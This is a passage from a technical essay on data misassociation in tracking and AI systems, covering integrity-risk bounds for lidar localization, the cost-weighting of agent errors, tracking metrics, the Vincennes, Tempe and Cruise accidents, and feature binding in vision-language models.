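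In the same model, a false alarm does twice as much damage as a tracked object, so the exponent becomes −π(β + 2β<sub>FA</sub>)σ², where β<sub>FA</sub> is the density of false alarms. An object that the robot sees but doesn't track would act much like a false alarm, because its measurement doesn't belong to any other track. A robot that tracks only the cup it was asked for therefore loses most of the benefit of joint assignment.

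The least realistic assumption is that the objects are scattered at random. Cups cannot overlap, and people often set them out in rows. If the objects stood in a square grid with the same density, they would be 22 centimetres apart, and at σ = 3 centimetres the robot would choose wrongly only about 0.04 percent of the time. But if one white cup touches the blue one on an otherwise empty counter, with their centres 8 centimetres apart, the error rate is 9 percent. *Misassociation Probability in M2TA and T2TA* (Areta, Bar-Shalom and Rothrock, 2007) finds that the error for such pairs depends on their predicted separation, scaled by the uncertainty. The density formula is useful for comparing scenes and sensors, but a designer who knows the layout should use the actual distances.

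Both calculations also assume that σ is accurate and that the robot uses only position. The error rate could be lower if the robot also used colour, or higher if its filter were overconfident. Li and Bar-Shalom warn that the assumed error distribution becomes less accurate as a track drifts away from its target.

### Integrity risk

Aviation uses a measure called integrity risk for how often a system is dangerously wrong, which the error rate doesn't show. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that, during a given operation, the position error exceeds a set limit, called the alert limit, while the system still offers its position as usable and no effective warning reaches the user in time. Since a system cannot observe its own error, it calculates a protection level, an estimate of the largest error it could plausibly have.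 If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system should stop offering its position.

Reid, Houts and colleagues set very strict safety targets for self-driving cars at Ford in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). They started from the fatality rate of commercial aviation, about a hundredth of the rate on American roads per vehicle mile, and set a target of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile. They assumed one fatal crash for every hundred failures and split the allowed failures equally between the vehicle's hardware and the automated driver, which left each with 10⁻⁸ failures per mile. For localization, the car's knowledge of its own position, they set the allowed probability of failure at 10⁻⁸ per hour. The sideways alert limit is 0.57 metres on freeways and 0.29 metres on local streets.

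To include wrong matches in the calculation, engineers split the danger into two cases. Let *D* be a dangerous error without warning, and let *C* mean that every match so far has been correct. Then

P(*D*) = P(*D* | *C*) P(*C*) + P(*D* | not *C*) [1 − P(*C*)]

The first term comes from ordinary sensor noise, which the filter's covariance describes. The probability of danger after a wrong match is much harder to know, because it depends on which objects the system confused. The cautious choice is to set it to 1, and the equation becomes

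P(*D*) ≤ 1 − [1 − P(*D* | *C*)] × P(*C*)

Suppose that the probability of danger is 10⁻⁷ when all matches are correct, and that the probability of at least one wrong match is 10⁻⁴. The upper bound on the probability of danger is then about 1.001 × 10⁻⁴, and wrong matches account for 99.9 percent of it. A perfect sensor with the same matching would lower the bound by about 0.1 percent.

Assuming that every wrong match is dangerous is often too pessimistic. If a car confuses two posts close together, its estimated position may shift by less than the alert limit. But even if only one wrong match in a hundred were dangerous, the total risk would still be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, eleven times the risk with correct matches.

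The requirement gets harder to meet the longer a filter runs, because the effect of an old mistake carries into the current estimate. P(*C*) therefore has to cover every scan since the filter started. At ten scans a second, with a 10⁻⁴ chance of a first wrong match at each scan, the chance of at least one wrong match reaches almost 6 percent after a minute.

### How lidar research bounds the chance of a correct match

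Much of the work on P(*C*) concerns lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A vehicle can locate itself by matching posts and tree trunks in a lidar scan to landmarks on a map. Guaranteeing safety requires a lower bound on P(*C*), a value that the true probability cannot fall below.

In *Local Nearest Neighbor Integrity Risk Evaluation for Robot Navigation*, Duenas Arana, Joerger and Spenko use the distance between landmarks to bound the probability of a wrong match. A wrong landmark can fit better than the right one only if the combined prediction and sensor error exceeds half the distance between the two, with both error and distance measured relative to the uncertainty. A chi-square distribution gives the probability that the error stays below this threshold for the closest wrong landmark. The robot can calculate the bound one scan ahead and warn when it cannot guarantee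 safety.

This type of bound is safe but loose, because it treats every large error as a possible wrong match, whatever its direction. In the kitchen, an error that moves the expected position away from the white cup cannot make the robot choose it. *A New Data Association Method Using Kalman Filter Innovation Vector Projections* (Joerger and Hassani, 2020) reports a simulation with two landmarks. The matches were correct 87 percent of the time, but the distance-based bound guaranteed only 26 percent.

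Their alternative takes direction into account. A wrong match changes the innovation, the difference between measured and predicted positions, in a way that the system can work out beforehand from the map. The method projects the innovation onto a chosen direction, so that each possible set of matches gets a single signed number, and selects the set with the smallest one. For each wrong set *j*, let *mⱼ* be the expected gap between its number and the correct one, and let *sⱼ* be the standard deviation of that gap. The chance that noise closes the gap is *Q*(*mⱼ*/*sⱼ*), where *Q*(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. Adding up these chances gives the bound

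P(*C*) ≥ 1 − Σ*ⱼ* *Q*(*mⱼ*/*sⱼ*)

for a single scan. In the same simulation it guaranteed 86.9 percent, almost exactly the true figure. With three landmarks, the true figure was 88.2 percent, and the two bounds gave 35.5 and 88 percent.

*Data Association Using Innovation Projections for Landmark-Based Localization* (Joerger, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) presents the full version of the method. The method's projection direction is the average of the changes that all the wrong sets of matches would cause. In an indoor test, a small vehicle with a lidar and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, drove a figure of eight among four cylinders. With an alert limit of 25 centimetres, the older bound on integrity risk rose to 10⁻¹ within three seconds, while the new one stayed below 10⁻⁵ for the whole test. In a 130-second drive on a street, with an alert limit of 35 centimetres,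 the new bound was again orders of magnitude lower.

The 2025 paper also reports that the new method makes fewer wrong matches, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the tighter bound. In the 2020 simulation both methods made the same mistakes, and in the 2025 simulation of a moving vehicle neither made any.

In that last simulation, every match was correct in all 10,000 trials, but for about 15 metres of the route the older bound overestimated the risk by orders of magnitude. A vehicle that relied on such a loose bound might have stopped or handed over control for no reason. Engineers count such interruptions as a loss of availability, the share of time in which the system can be used. Yan and colleagues describe the same trade-off in satellite navigation, where cautious models of rare large errors inflate the protection level and reduce availability.

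The new method can require a lot of computation because it considers every way of assigning the landmarks, and the number of ways grows as quickly as the number of pairings in joint assignment. Joerger, Hassani and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

Better information can improve the matches. *Analytical and Empirical Navigation Safety Evaluation of a Tightly Integrated Lidar/IMU* (2023) uses an inertial sensor to sharpen the predicted position and compares how brightly objects reflect the laser, which can help tell an aluminium pole from a pedestrian. Using only the most distinctive landmarks also lowers the risk of a wrong match, but it leaves fewer spare landmarks for detecting an object that isn't on the map.

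Learned systems have had more trouble with strict targets. *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* used neural networks to estimate how far off a camera-based position might be. The method met a risk requirement of 0.01, though with many false alarms. Under a stricter requirement, either the failure rate didn't fall to match or false alarms increased significantly. The researchers suspected that the network's estimate of its own uncertainty was not accurate enough for rarer errors. The result covers one method from 2021, but 0.01 is far looser than the targets Reid and colleagues derived, even allowing for the different units.

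### Weighing errors by their cost

Integrity risk treats all errors beyond the alert limit as equally bad. This is reasonable for a car leaving its lane, but an agent choosing among objects can make mistakes with very different consequences. The expected harm from misassociation is

E[harm] = Σ*ⱼ*<sub>≠*t*</sub> *pⱼcⱼ*

where *t* is the target, *pⱼ* is the probability that the system chooses the wrong candidate *j*, and *cⱼ* is the cost if it does.

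Suppose two computer-use agents each have to click "Review details" on 1,000 invoices, and each clicks in the right place 98 percent of the time. The first agent's 20 errors all land on empty background, so it only has to try again, which costs perhaps 10 cents each time, or 2 euros in total. The second agent's 20 errors all land on "Pay now". If it costs 150 euros on average to recover a payment or absorb the loss, the total is 3,000 euros. The second agent's errors cost 1,500 times as much even though both agents are equally accurate. The second agent would need an accuracy of about 99.999 percent to bring the cost of its errors down to 2 euros.

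A click on background is not a misassociation, so the first agent's 2 euros belong in a separate term for misses. A benchmark that reports only accuracy gives both agents the same score. To compare them, a tester has to record where the wrong clicks land and what they do.

Designers can also use the formula to find ways to reduce harm without making the agent more accurate in general. In the example of the touching cups, the robot chose the white cup 9 percent of the time. Moving the white cup until the centres are 16 centimetres apart lowers this to about 0.4 percent. Separating "Pay now" from "Review details" on the screen may have a similar effect, though a computer-use agent's errors need not follow a normal distribution. A designer can also lower *cⱼ*, for instance by holding each payment for an hour so that someone can cancel it.

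The same candidate can be both a likely wrong match and a harmful one. The accounts agent is most likely to confuse Norbury-0471 with Norbury-0417, which is also the invoice whose loss would harm the firm most. Averaging the harm equally over all the invoices in the list would understate the expected harm, because most of them would do little harm if lost or are unlikely to be chosen.

The probability and harm of a wrong match are hard to estimate. Rare confusions may never occur in a test. If a system never clicked "Pay now" by mistake in 300 trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At 150 euros per mistake, that rate would mean an expected harm of 1.50 euros per click. The harm may also depend on facts the agent cannot see, such as whether another copy of the invoice exists.

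### Is a wrong match worse than a miss?

Wrong matches are generally likely to do more harm than misses because they are harder to notice. When an agent fails to find its target, the gripper closes on air or the software returns an error, and the agent or a person can try something else. When it acts on the wrong object, the gripper still registers a firm hold, or the software confirms that it has deleted an invoice. These signals are accurate, but they don't show whether the object was the right one. The agent then moves on to the next step, and the damage can grow until somebody notices.

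In the accounts example, if the agent cannot find Norbury-0471, it reports the problem and someone deletes the duplicate by hand. But if it deletes Norbury-0417 instead, it reports success, and the firm may not learn of the mistake until the supplier complains about an unpaid bill. By then the firm may owe a late fee, and the month's accounts may be wrong.

The standard tracking filter's equations have the same asymmetry, because the variance falls after any match, right or wrong, but not after a miss. Suppose the track is exactly where the blue cup is, and the filter mistakes the white cup, 8 centimetres away, for the blue one. If the prediction and the camera are equally precise, the track moves to the midpoint between the cups. If neither cup moves, the filter is then equally likely to choose either one at the next scan. After a miss, the track would have stayed with the blue cup.

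In the street test by Joerger, Hassani and colleagues, the vehicle's reported uncertainty about its position reflected a missed detection. Between about 40 and 60 seconds into the drive, the software failed to detect a group of temporary roadwork posts consistently, and the uncertainty grew. Later, the software did detect a second group of posts. The reported uncertainty stayed small there, even though posts so close together could have increased the risk of a wrong match.

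This supports the claim that misses are easier to notice, at least in systems that track their own uncertainty. It doesn't establish that wrong matches do more harm overall, which would require records of both kinds of error and their costs in the same task. There are also clear cases where the miss is worse:

- A car that assigns a speed measurement to the wrong one of two pedestrians may still brake for both. A car that detects neither may hit them.
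- If someone asks an agent to stop a fraudulent payment and it fails to find the payment, the money is gone. Stopping a legitimate payment by mistake causes a delay.
- An agent that searches for a patient's allergies and finds none may report "no known allergies". This miss is as silent as any wrong match.

A wrong match can also be easy to notice. If a robot brings a white cup to someone who asked for a blue one, the person will see the mistake at once unless they are blind or not paying attention. Accounting software may block an agent from deleting an invoice that somebody has already paid. A wrong match does almost no harm if the agent only opens the wrong invoice, reads the number and closes it.

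A miss can be dangerous even when the system reports it correctly. A car that detects that its position estimate is unreliable may have to stop, which is itself risky on a freeway. A kitchen robot can stop safely and ask for help.

The claim therefore holds best when the action has a lasting effect and the confirmation doesn't identify the object. Deleting a record, paying a bill and giving someone a drink can meet both conditions. For these actions, a designer should usually accept some extra misses to prevent a wrong match. An emergency brake needs the opposite setting, because its main purpose is to avoid missing anything. A miss can also lead to a wrong match, because a tracker that misses its target may take the nearest distractor instead, as in the calculation with the faulty camera.

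### What safety standards cover

A misassociation can happen even when every part works as designed, whereas safety engineering traditionally concentrates on faults, such as a broken sensor or a software crash. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, addresses this kind of problem as "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards from functions that are inadequate for the situation and from foreseeable misuse. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems.

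ISO 21448 can be used to analyse wrong matches. Manufacturers who follow the standard identify conditions that can trigger hazardous behaviour, which could include a cluster of similar posts beside the road. They also search for hazardous situations that they don't yet know about, which matters for learned matchers because their confusions are hard to predict from the design. Developers of household robots can use the same method, but the standard applies only to road vehicles.

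The main standard for robots that work around people outside factories is ISO 13482. The edition published by ISO (2014) has a clause on "hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions", and that heading is broad enough to include bringing someone the wrong cup. ISO says the standard mainly covers hazards related to human care, and includes domestic animals and property where appropriate, so descaling fluid in a drink clearly falls within its scope. According to BSI, the British standards body, a companion document describes how to test the reliability of autonomous decisions.

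Under ISO (2019) guidance on applying the standard, the manufacturer is fully responsible for a robot's autonomous actions. A user who operates the robot as intended is not responsible for harm from its decisions. The manufacturer has to judge which decisions the robot can make alone without an unacceptable risk. For example, it might let the robot choose between two clean cups but not between two medicine bottles. The expected-harm calculation is one way to make this judgment.

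The guidance also assumes that robots have little autonomy and mostly make simple decisions. This was reasonable in 2019, but it fits poorly with robots that use vision-language-action models to follow open-ended instructions. A manufacturer can't list every object that such a robot might confuse in a stranger's kitchen, the way it could list the decisions of a robot that only fetches one of five known objects.

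ISO has been revising the standard, and the 2024 draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has separate clauses on autonomous decisions and actions and on localization and navigation. Each clause has requirements for safe design, protective measures and testing. The final draft, which was in ISO's approval phase in June 2026, extends the scope to service robots in professional and commercial use. Factory robots come under another standard, ISO 10218. According to The Robot Report, its recent revision offers more precise safety guidelines and adds requirements for robots that work alongside people.

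None of these robot standards applies to the accounts agent, which has no body and would create no physical hazard by deleting the wrong invoice.

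## Losing track of which object is which: three accidents

A robot that watches a counter for ten minutes has to match each new measurement correctly and also keep each track on the same object, so that what it learned about the blue cup in the first minute still describes the blue cup in the tenth. This is called maintaining identity over time, and it can fail in several ways.

After an identity switch, the robot applies its record of the blue cup, including the note that it holds tea, to the white cup. In a broken track, the robot ends a cup's record while the cup is still there, then starts a new record for the same cup. It attaches nothing to the wrong cup, but it loses the earlier information, including how fast the cup was moving.

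Reusing an identifier causes trouble even when the tracks are perfect. If the robot deletes track 7 and later gives that number to another cup, anyone still using the old number gets information about the wrong cup. Hidden parts cause trouble for systems that track an object's parts separately. When one part goes out of sight, the system keeps estimating its position, and a bad estimate can spoil the prediction for the part still in view.

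### How a score can hide a swap

Suppose a camera films two cups for 100 frames. The tracker finds both cups in every frame, but halfway through, the two tracks swap cups and stay swapped. One common score, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), adds up the mistakes in all frames:

MOTA = 1 − (FN + FP + IDSW) / GT

FN is the number of missed objects, FP is the number of false detections, and IDSW is the number of times an object's track changes. GT is the number of true object positions, which is 2 × 100 = 200 here. The tracker has no misses or false detections, and each cup changes track once, so its MOTA is 1 − 2/200 = 0.99.

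Another score, IDF1, compares whole tracks. It pairs each object with at most one track for the entire video, choosing the pairs that agree in the most frames:

IDF1 = 2 IDTP / (2 IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

IDTP counts the detections in which an object has its paired track. IDFP counts the tracker's remaining detections, and IDFN counts the true positions that the paired tracks fail to cover. Whichever way the cups and tracks are paired, each cup has the right track in only 50 frames. All three counts are therefore 100, and IDF1 is 200/400 = 0.5.

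MOTA penalizes a swap only in the frame where it happens, and by the same amount as missing both cups in one frame. It also penalizes a tracker for correcting itself. If the tracks swap back after ten frames, there are four changes instead of two, and MOTA falls to 0.98. But IDF1 rises to 0.9, because each cup now has the right track in 90 frames.

IDF1 is better than MOTA for finding swaps, but it doesn't distinguish them from breaks. If both tracks had ended at the midpoint and the tracker had started new ones on the same cups, MOTA would again be 0.99 and IDF1 0.5. But the robot would then have no record of what each cup holds, whereas after a swap it has a wrong one. To tell the two errors apart, a tester has to check whether each object's new track number previously belonged to another object.

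### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the airliner correctly. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's data tapes show the plane climbing steadily from takeoff until the missiles hit it about seven minutes later. But the crew attributed another aircraft's identification signal to the airliner, and may have attributed another aircraft's movements to it too.

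The signal came through identification friend or foe, a system in which an aircraft's transponder answers a radio query with a code. Only military aircraft send Mode II replies, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. The airliner sent only a Mode III code, 6760. But about three minutes after takeoff, the operator in charge of identification reported a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

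The investigators traced this to the operator's equipment. As the airliner left Bandar Abbas, the operator selected it on the console and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The equipment displayed replies only from a limited range of distances, and this range did not move with the selected aircraft. As the airliner flew towards the ship, the range still covered the area near the airport, where military aircraft were parked. Atmospheric conditions that day also let radio signals travel unusually far. A reply from a parked aircraft could therefore appear on the display as if it came from the airliner.

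Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history command, writes in *The Fog of War* that the signal most likely came from an F-14 on the ground. The Department of Defense report is less specific and allows for an F-4 fighter or a C-130 transport plane. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, considered a parked aircraft plausible but wrote that nobody could verify the source.

If the signal did come from a parked aircraft, this is a clear misassociation, because the crew attached a genuine signal to a real aircraft that hadn't sent it. The display's window was a kind of gate, but it stayed where the operator had left it, whereas a tracking filter moves its gate to the predicted position at every scan.

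Aegis also matched identification signals to tracks automatically, and it linked only the correct civilian code, Mode III, to the airliner. This didn't correct the crew's belief that the plane was an F-14 because, as Cox explains, Iranian military aircraft were known to send both modes.

### Track 4474

The other possible misassociation involved a reused track number. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same plane as 4131, and the ships shared their tracks over a radio data link. Aegis matched both records to one aircraft, kept the number 4131 and released 4474 for reuse.

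Dotterway's 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, describes what happened next. Another American ship happened to give the number 4474 to a Navy A-6 attack jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship passed this track to the Vincennes. Aegis had changed the airliner's number automatically, without alerting anyone. Captain Will Rogers of the Vincennes then asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, and got the jet's data.

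Cox gives the reply as "TN 4474 is descending, speed 450 knots", where TN stands for track number. That was true of the jet. About five minutes after the airliner took off, the two aircraft compared as follows:

| | Airliner (4131) | Navy jet (4474) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the ship | 20 nautical miles | 110 nautical miles |
| Direction from the ship | North-northeast | Southeast |
| Altitude | 10,000 feet, climbing | 11,900 feet, descending |
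| Speed | 360 knots | 448 knots |

On this account, the crew first mistook the captain's question for one about the jet, then wrongly attributed the jet's movements to the airliner. The reply sounded right because it repeated the number in the question. Similarly, if the accounts office reissued the number 0471 to a new invoice, a manager who asked whether 0471 was a duplicate could get a truthful answer about the new one.

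There is good evidence that track number 4474 was reused. The Department of Defense timeline records that an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds when it was 110 nautical miles away. The report concludes that no "track crossover" occurred because the number 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once, but this doesn't rule out confusion over 4474.

The evidence for the captain's question is weaker. Dotterway relied largely on interviews with Rogers, who clearly stood to benefit from this explanation. A recording might have settled the matter, but the ship recorded its radio circuits and not its internal voice communications (Roberts, 1992, *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*).

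### Stress, expectation and command

The Department of Defense investigators instead thought that stress and expectation had led crew members to distort the data unconsciously and report that the airliner was descending. They called this "scenario fulfillment". The crew had received warnings of a possible attack around the Fourth of July, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The investigators also suggested that the crew member who reported the descent most insistently might have misread his display, or that others had mistaken his distance readings for altitudes.

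Roberts compares the explanations without choosing between them. Five psychologists told Congress that stress had clearly contributed. But according to Rogers, the medical team that visited the ship thought it highly implausible that five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, would all misperceive the data in the same way.

The recorded figures give each side some support. Two operators remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, close to the jet's 448 and well above the airliner's maximum of 385. But Aegis dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator selected it, at about the time the most insistent reports of a descent began. The jet could explain how the crew first got the idea, but it doesn't explain well the reports that continued until the missiles were in the air. Both explanations could be partly right, since a crew that already expected an attack would have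 been less likely to question the jet's data.

It is also unclear how much either misassociation affected the decision to fire. A critical article from the U.S. Naval Institute points out that Rogers had announced that he intended to shoot before the airliner came within 20 miles. If track 4474 reappeared only at that distance, its reappearance can't have caused his initial decision. But Rogers held fire at 20 miles and made the final decision more than a minute later, when a false report of a descent could still have influenced that decision.

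The senior officers who reviewed the Department of Defense investigation disagreed about how much the last report of a rapid descent mattered. Crist wrote that it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that it settled the matter. Crowe also doubted that the military signal was critical, because without it the plane would still have been unidentified and the crew would have assumed it was hostile.

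Other factors that didn't involve mismatched data also contributed to the disaster. Cox recounts that Rogers chased the gunboats into Iranian waters, under the airliner's flight path. A gun then jammed, and a sharp turn to aim another gun threw loose equipment around the control room. A sailor checked the airline schedule but didn't find the flight, partly because it had left 27 minutes late. The crew sent repeated warnings, but only on distress frequencies that the pilot may not have been listening to.

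The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, had much the same radar information and concluded that the plane was a civilian airliner. It was climbing gradually and wasn't emitting the signals of an F-14. Carlson didn't tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that its more advanced radar gave its crew better information.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash using the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her a pedestrian.

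The software used an object's label to predict where it would go. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually travel along the lane, and combined this assumption with the object's earlier positions (its tracking history). It treated an object labelled "other" as static. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
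|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Static after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
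| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

Software can't work out an object's speed from a single position. After most of the label changes, it treated the walking woman as a new object that was standing still. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software still predicted her path incorrectly, because it projected that vehicles and bicycles would follow the lane and she was walking across it.

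At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around an object it had classified as static. By 1.2 seconds, steering around it was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do out of concern that false alarms would cause sudden braking. By then, braking within the permitted limits could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

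Even a fairly late correct prediction would probably have helped. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash. Within the software's braking limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres if the brakes had responded without delay.

The sensors kept detecting the woman until the crash, but the software repeatedly discarded the record of her movement. This was a broken track rather than a swap, because the software didn't give her the history of a car or cyclist. The label "bicycle" did fit the bicycle she was pushing, but the software seems to have treated the woman and the bicycle as one object, so it had no second object to confuse her with. Under the definition used here, the wrong labels were classification errors.

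A tracking score might not have reflected this failure. If the software kept the same track number for the woman while discarding her earlier positions, her track would have counted as unbroken under both MOTA and IDF1.

The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. The operator looked down at a mobile phone about six seconds before the crash and looked up only one second before it. The agency also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and failure to prevent them from becoming complacent about the automation, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the woman's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

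Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber also made the software account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognized the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, braked more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided the collision. The simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions, because the new software also labeled her correctly.

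### San Francisco, 2023

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus was articulated, with front and rear sections connected by a joint. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop ahead. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section blocked the car's view of the front section.

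The bus then slowed down. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would move with it. The car therefore braked too late, although the rear section was visibly slowing down.

This case only partly fits the definition. The bus's front and rear sections can count as separate candidates, because the system distinguished them and it mattered which one the car was about to hit. The software also used an estimate for the front section to predict the rear section's movement. But a misassociation requires the information to be correct for the object it belongs to, and this estimate was wrong for the front section too, because the whole bus was slowing down.

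The accident was therefore mainly a prediction error. The car relied on an outdated guess about the front section, which it couldn't see, when it had current measurements of the rear. Using the front's movement to predict the rear's is reasonable in itself, because the joint makes them move together.

With a small change, it would have been a true misassociation, for example if the bus had been turning left and the software had correctly measured the direction of the front section but recorded it as the direction of the rear section, which was still pointing straight ahead.

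Cruise traced the problem to a software version it had released on 12 January. It updated all 300 affected systems two days after the collision and concluded that the same failure would not recur. It reported no other collisions from this cause. The recall report doesn't describe how the new software works, so we can't tell whether Cruise changed its handling of hidden parts in general or only its handling of articulated vehicles.

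### What would have caught each error

In each accident, the system already had information that could have exposed the error, so better sensors would not have been the most direct remedy. Aegis had the airliner's altitude and civilian code, Uber's software had detected the woman in a series of positions, and the Cruise car's sensors could detect the rear of the bus.

The most direct remedy for the military signal error on the Vincennes was to make the display's window follow the selected aircraft, and the Department of Defense investigators recommended that the Navy look into this. The crew could also have compared the operator's report with the signals that Aegis had matched automatically. A missing Mode II reply would have removed a reason to call the plane an F-14, though it wouldn't have proved that the plane was civilian.

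Moving the window would not have helped with track 4474. The simplest check there was to include the aircraft's position in the reply. If the operator had said that 4474 was descending 110 miles to the southeast, the captain would have had a good chance of noticing that it was the wrong plane. The system could also have alerted the crew when it changed the number, or waited before reusing the old one so that anyone still using it would not get a different aircraft's data.

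Keeping the tracking history would have addressed the broken track in Tempe, but it would not have helped the Vincennes, whose computer had a complete and accurate history of the airliner. In San Francisco, part of the problem was that the software kept the history of the hidden section too long. It needed to compare its prediction for the rear section with each new measurement and use the measurement when the two diverged. The same comparison could have helped in Tempe, where the repeated changes in the object's measured position showed that it was not static.

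Both cars could also have used a check that doesn't depend on an object's identity. A car should avoid hitting a solid object in its lane, whether the object is a pedestrian, a bicycle or part of a bus. The Volvo's own emergency braking was partly such a check, though it also tried to recognize what was ahead. This kind of check would not have worked for the Vincennes, because the decision to fire depended on what the aircraft was.

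A check like this can also make a car brake for no good reason, which was Uber's original worry. Uber told the NTSB that it had seen no increase in false alarms after removing the one-second delay. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from 45 before the crash. At higher speeds, a car has to decide to brake from further away, when it is harder to tell what is ahead.

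## Attributes attached to the wrong object in vision-language models

The systems in these accidents kept a separate record for each object, so investigators could check which data had gone into which record. A vision-language model (VLM) usually has no such records. It encodes which cup is red and which is blue in a large array of unlabelled numbers, and it sometimes attributes one object's colour to another.

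### The binding problem

Suppose a red cup stands to the left of a blue one. A system could register red, blue, left, right and two cups without recording which colour goes with which position, and so be unable to distinguish this scene from one with the cups swapped. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the term "binding problem" for the task of matching features to the right objects.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure how much of this information a model holds. They describe each scene with a feature list *F*, which records the features that occur anywhere in the image, and an object list *O*, which records the combinations that occur, such as "red cup on the left". *O* determines *F*, but *F* usually doesn't determine *O*. If *Z* is the model's internal representation of the image, the binding information that it adds to the features is

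I(*O*; *Z* | *F*) = H(*O* | *F*) − H(*O* | *Z*, *F*)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the objects when only the features are known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known too. For the two cups the first term is one bit, since the features allow two arrangements. Six cups in six colours allow 720 arrangements, or about 9.5 bits.

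Huang and colleagues estimated the second term by training small classifiers, called probes, to recover the objects from the representation. They used images of 18 coloured shapes and DINOv2-Large, a widely used vision network. The single vector that summarizes an image held 42 percent of the binding information beyond the features, while the vectors for the image's small patches together held 94 percent. CLIP, an older model that matches images with captions, learns from a similar summary vector, which may be one reason early studies found it weak at binding. VLMs generally receive the patch vectors, so most of the information should reach them. However, the probes show only that the information is present, and a VLM may still fail to use it.

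### Illusory conjunctions

People make the same error when they see a scene only briefly. In 1982 Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt flashed coloured letters at observers, for example blue As and red Bs. According to *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres*, observers quite often reported a blue B or a red A. They reported these wrong combinations, which Treisman and Schmidt called illusory conjunctions, more often than they reported a feature that wasn't in the display, such as a green A. Misreading of colours alone would not explain that difference.

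According to Treisman's feature-integration theory, the visual system registers colours and shapes separately across the whole scene, and attention then joins the features at one location at a time. The theory predicted that features from different objects could combine when something overloads or diverts attention. It also explains why people take longer to find a green T among green Ls and red Ts as the number of letters grows, since they have to check the letters one after another.

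The role of attention is less settled than the errors themselves. According to a commentary in the Psychonomic Society's *AP&P Digital Event*, later research concentrated on what guides attention, while the claim that attention binds features remained in the background and some researchers denied it. Alongside Treisman's theory, *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) mentions a related one in which people collect an object's features in an "object file", which is close to what engineers call a track.

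### How a model can keep properties with objects

A VLM's vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each one into a vector. A language model then combines these vectors with the words of the question through attention. For each word, the model computes a query and compares it with a key for every patch and every earlier word. It then averages the information stored with those patches and words, giving the most weight to the closest matches.

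Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, points out that common VLM designs have no component for attaching features to objects, so the attention layers have to learn any binding during training. One way to bind features is to add a shared marker to everything that belongs to the same object. Researchers first found such markers, called binding IDs, in text-only language models. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a test for them. The experimenters subtract the average marker for one pair of words, add the marker for another pair, and check whether the model now answers with the other pair's attribute.

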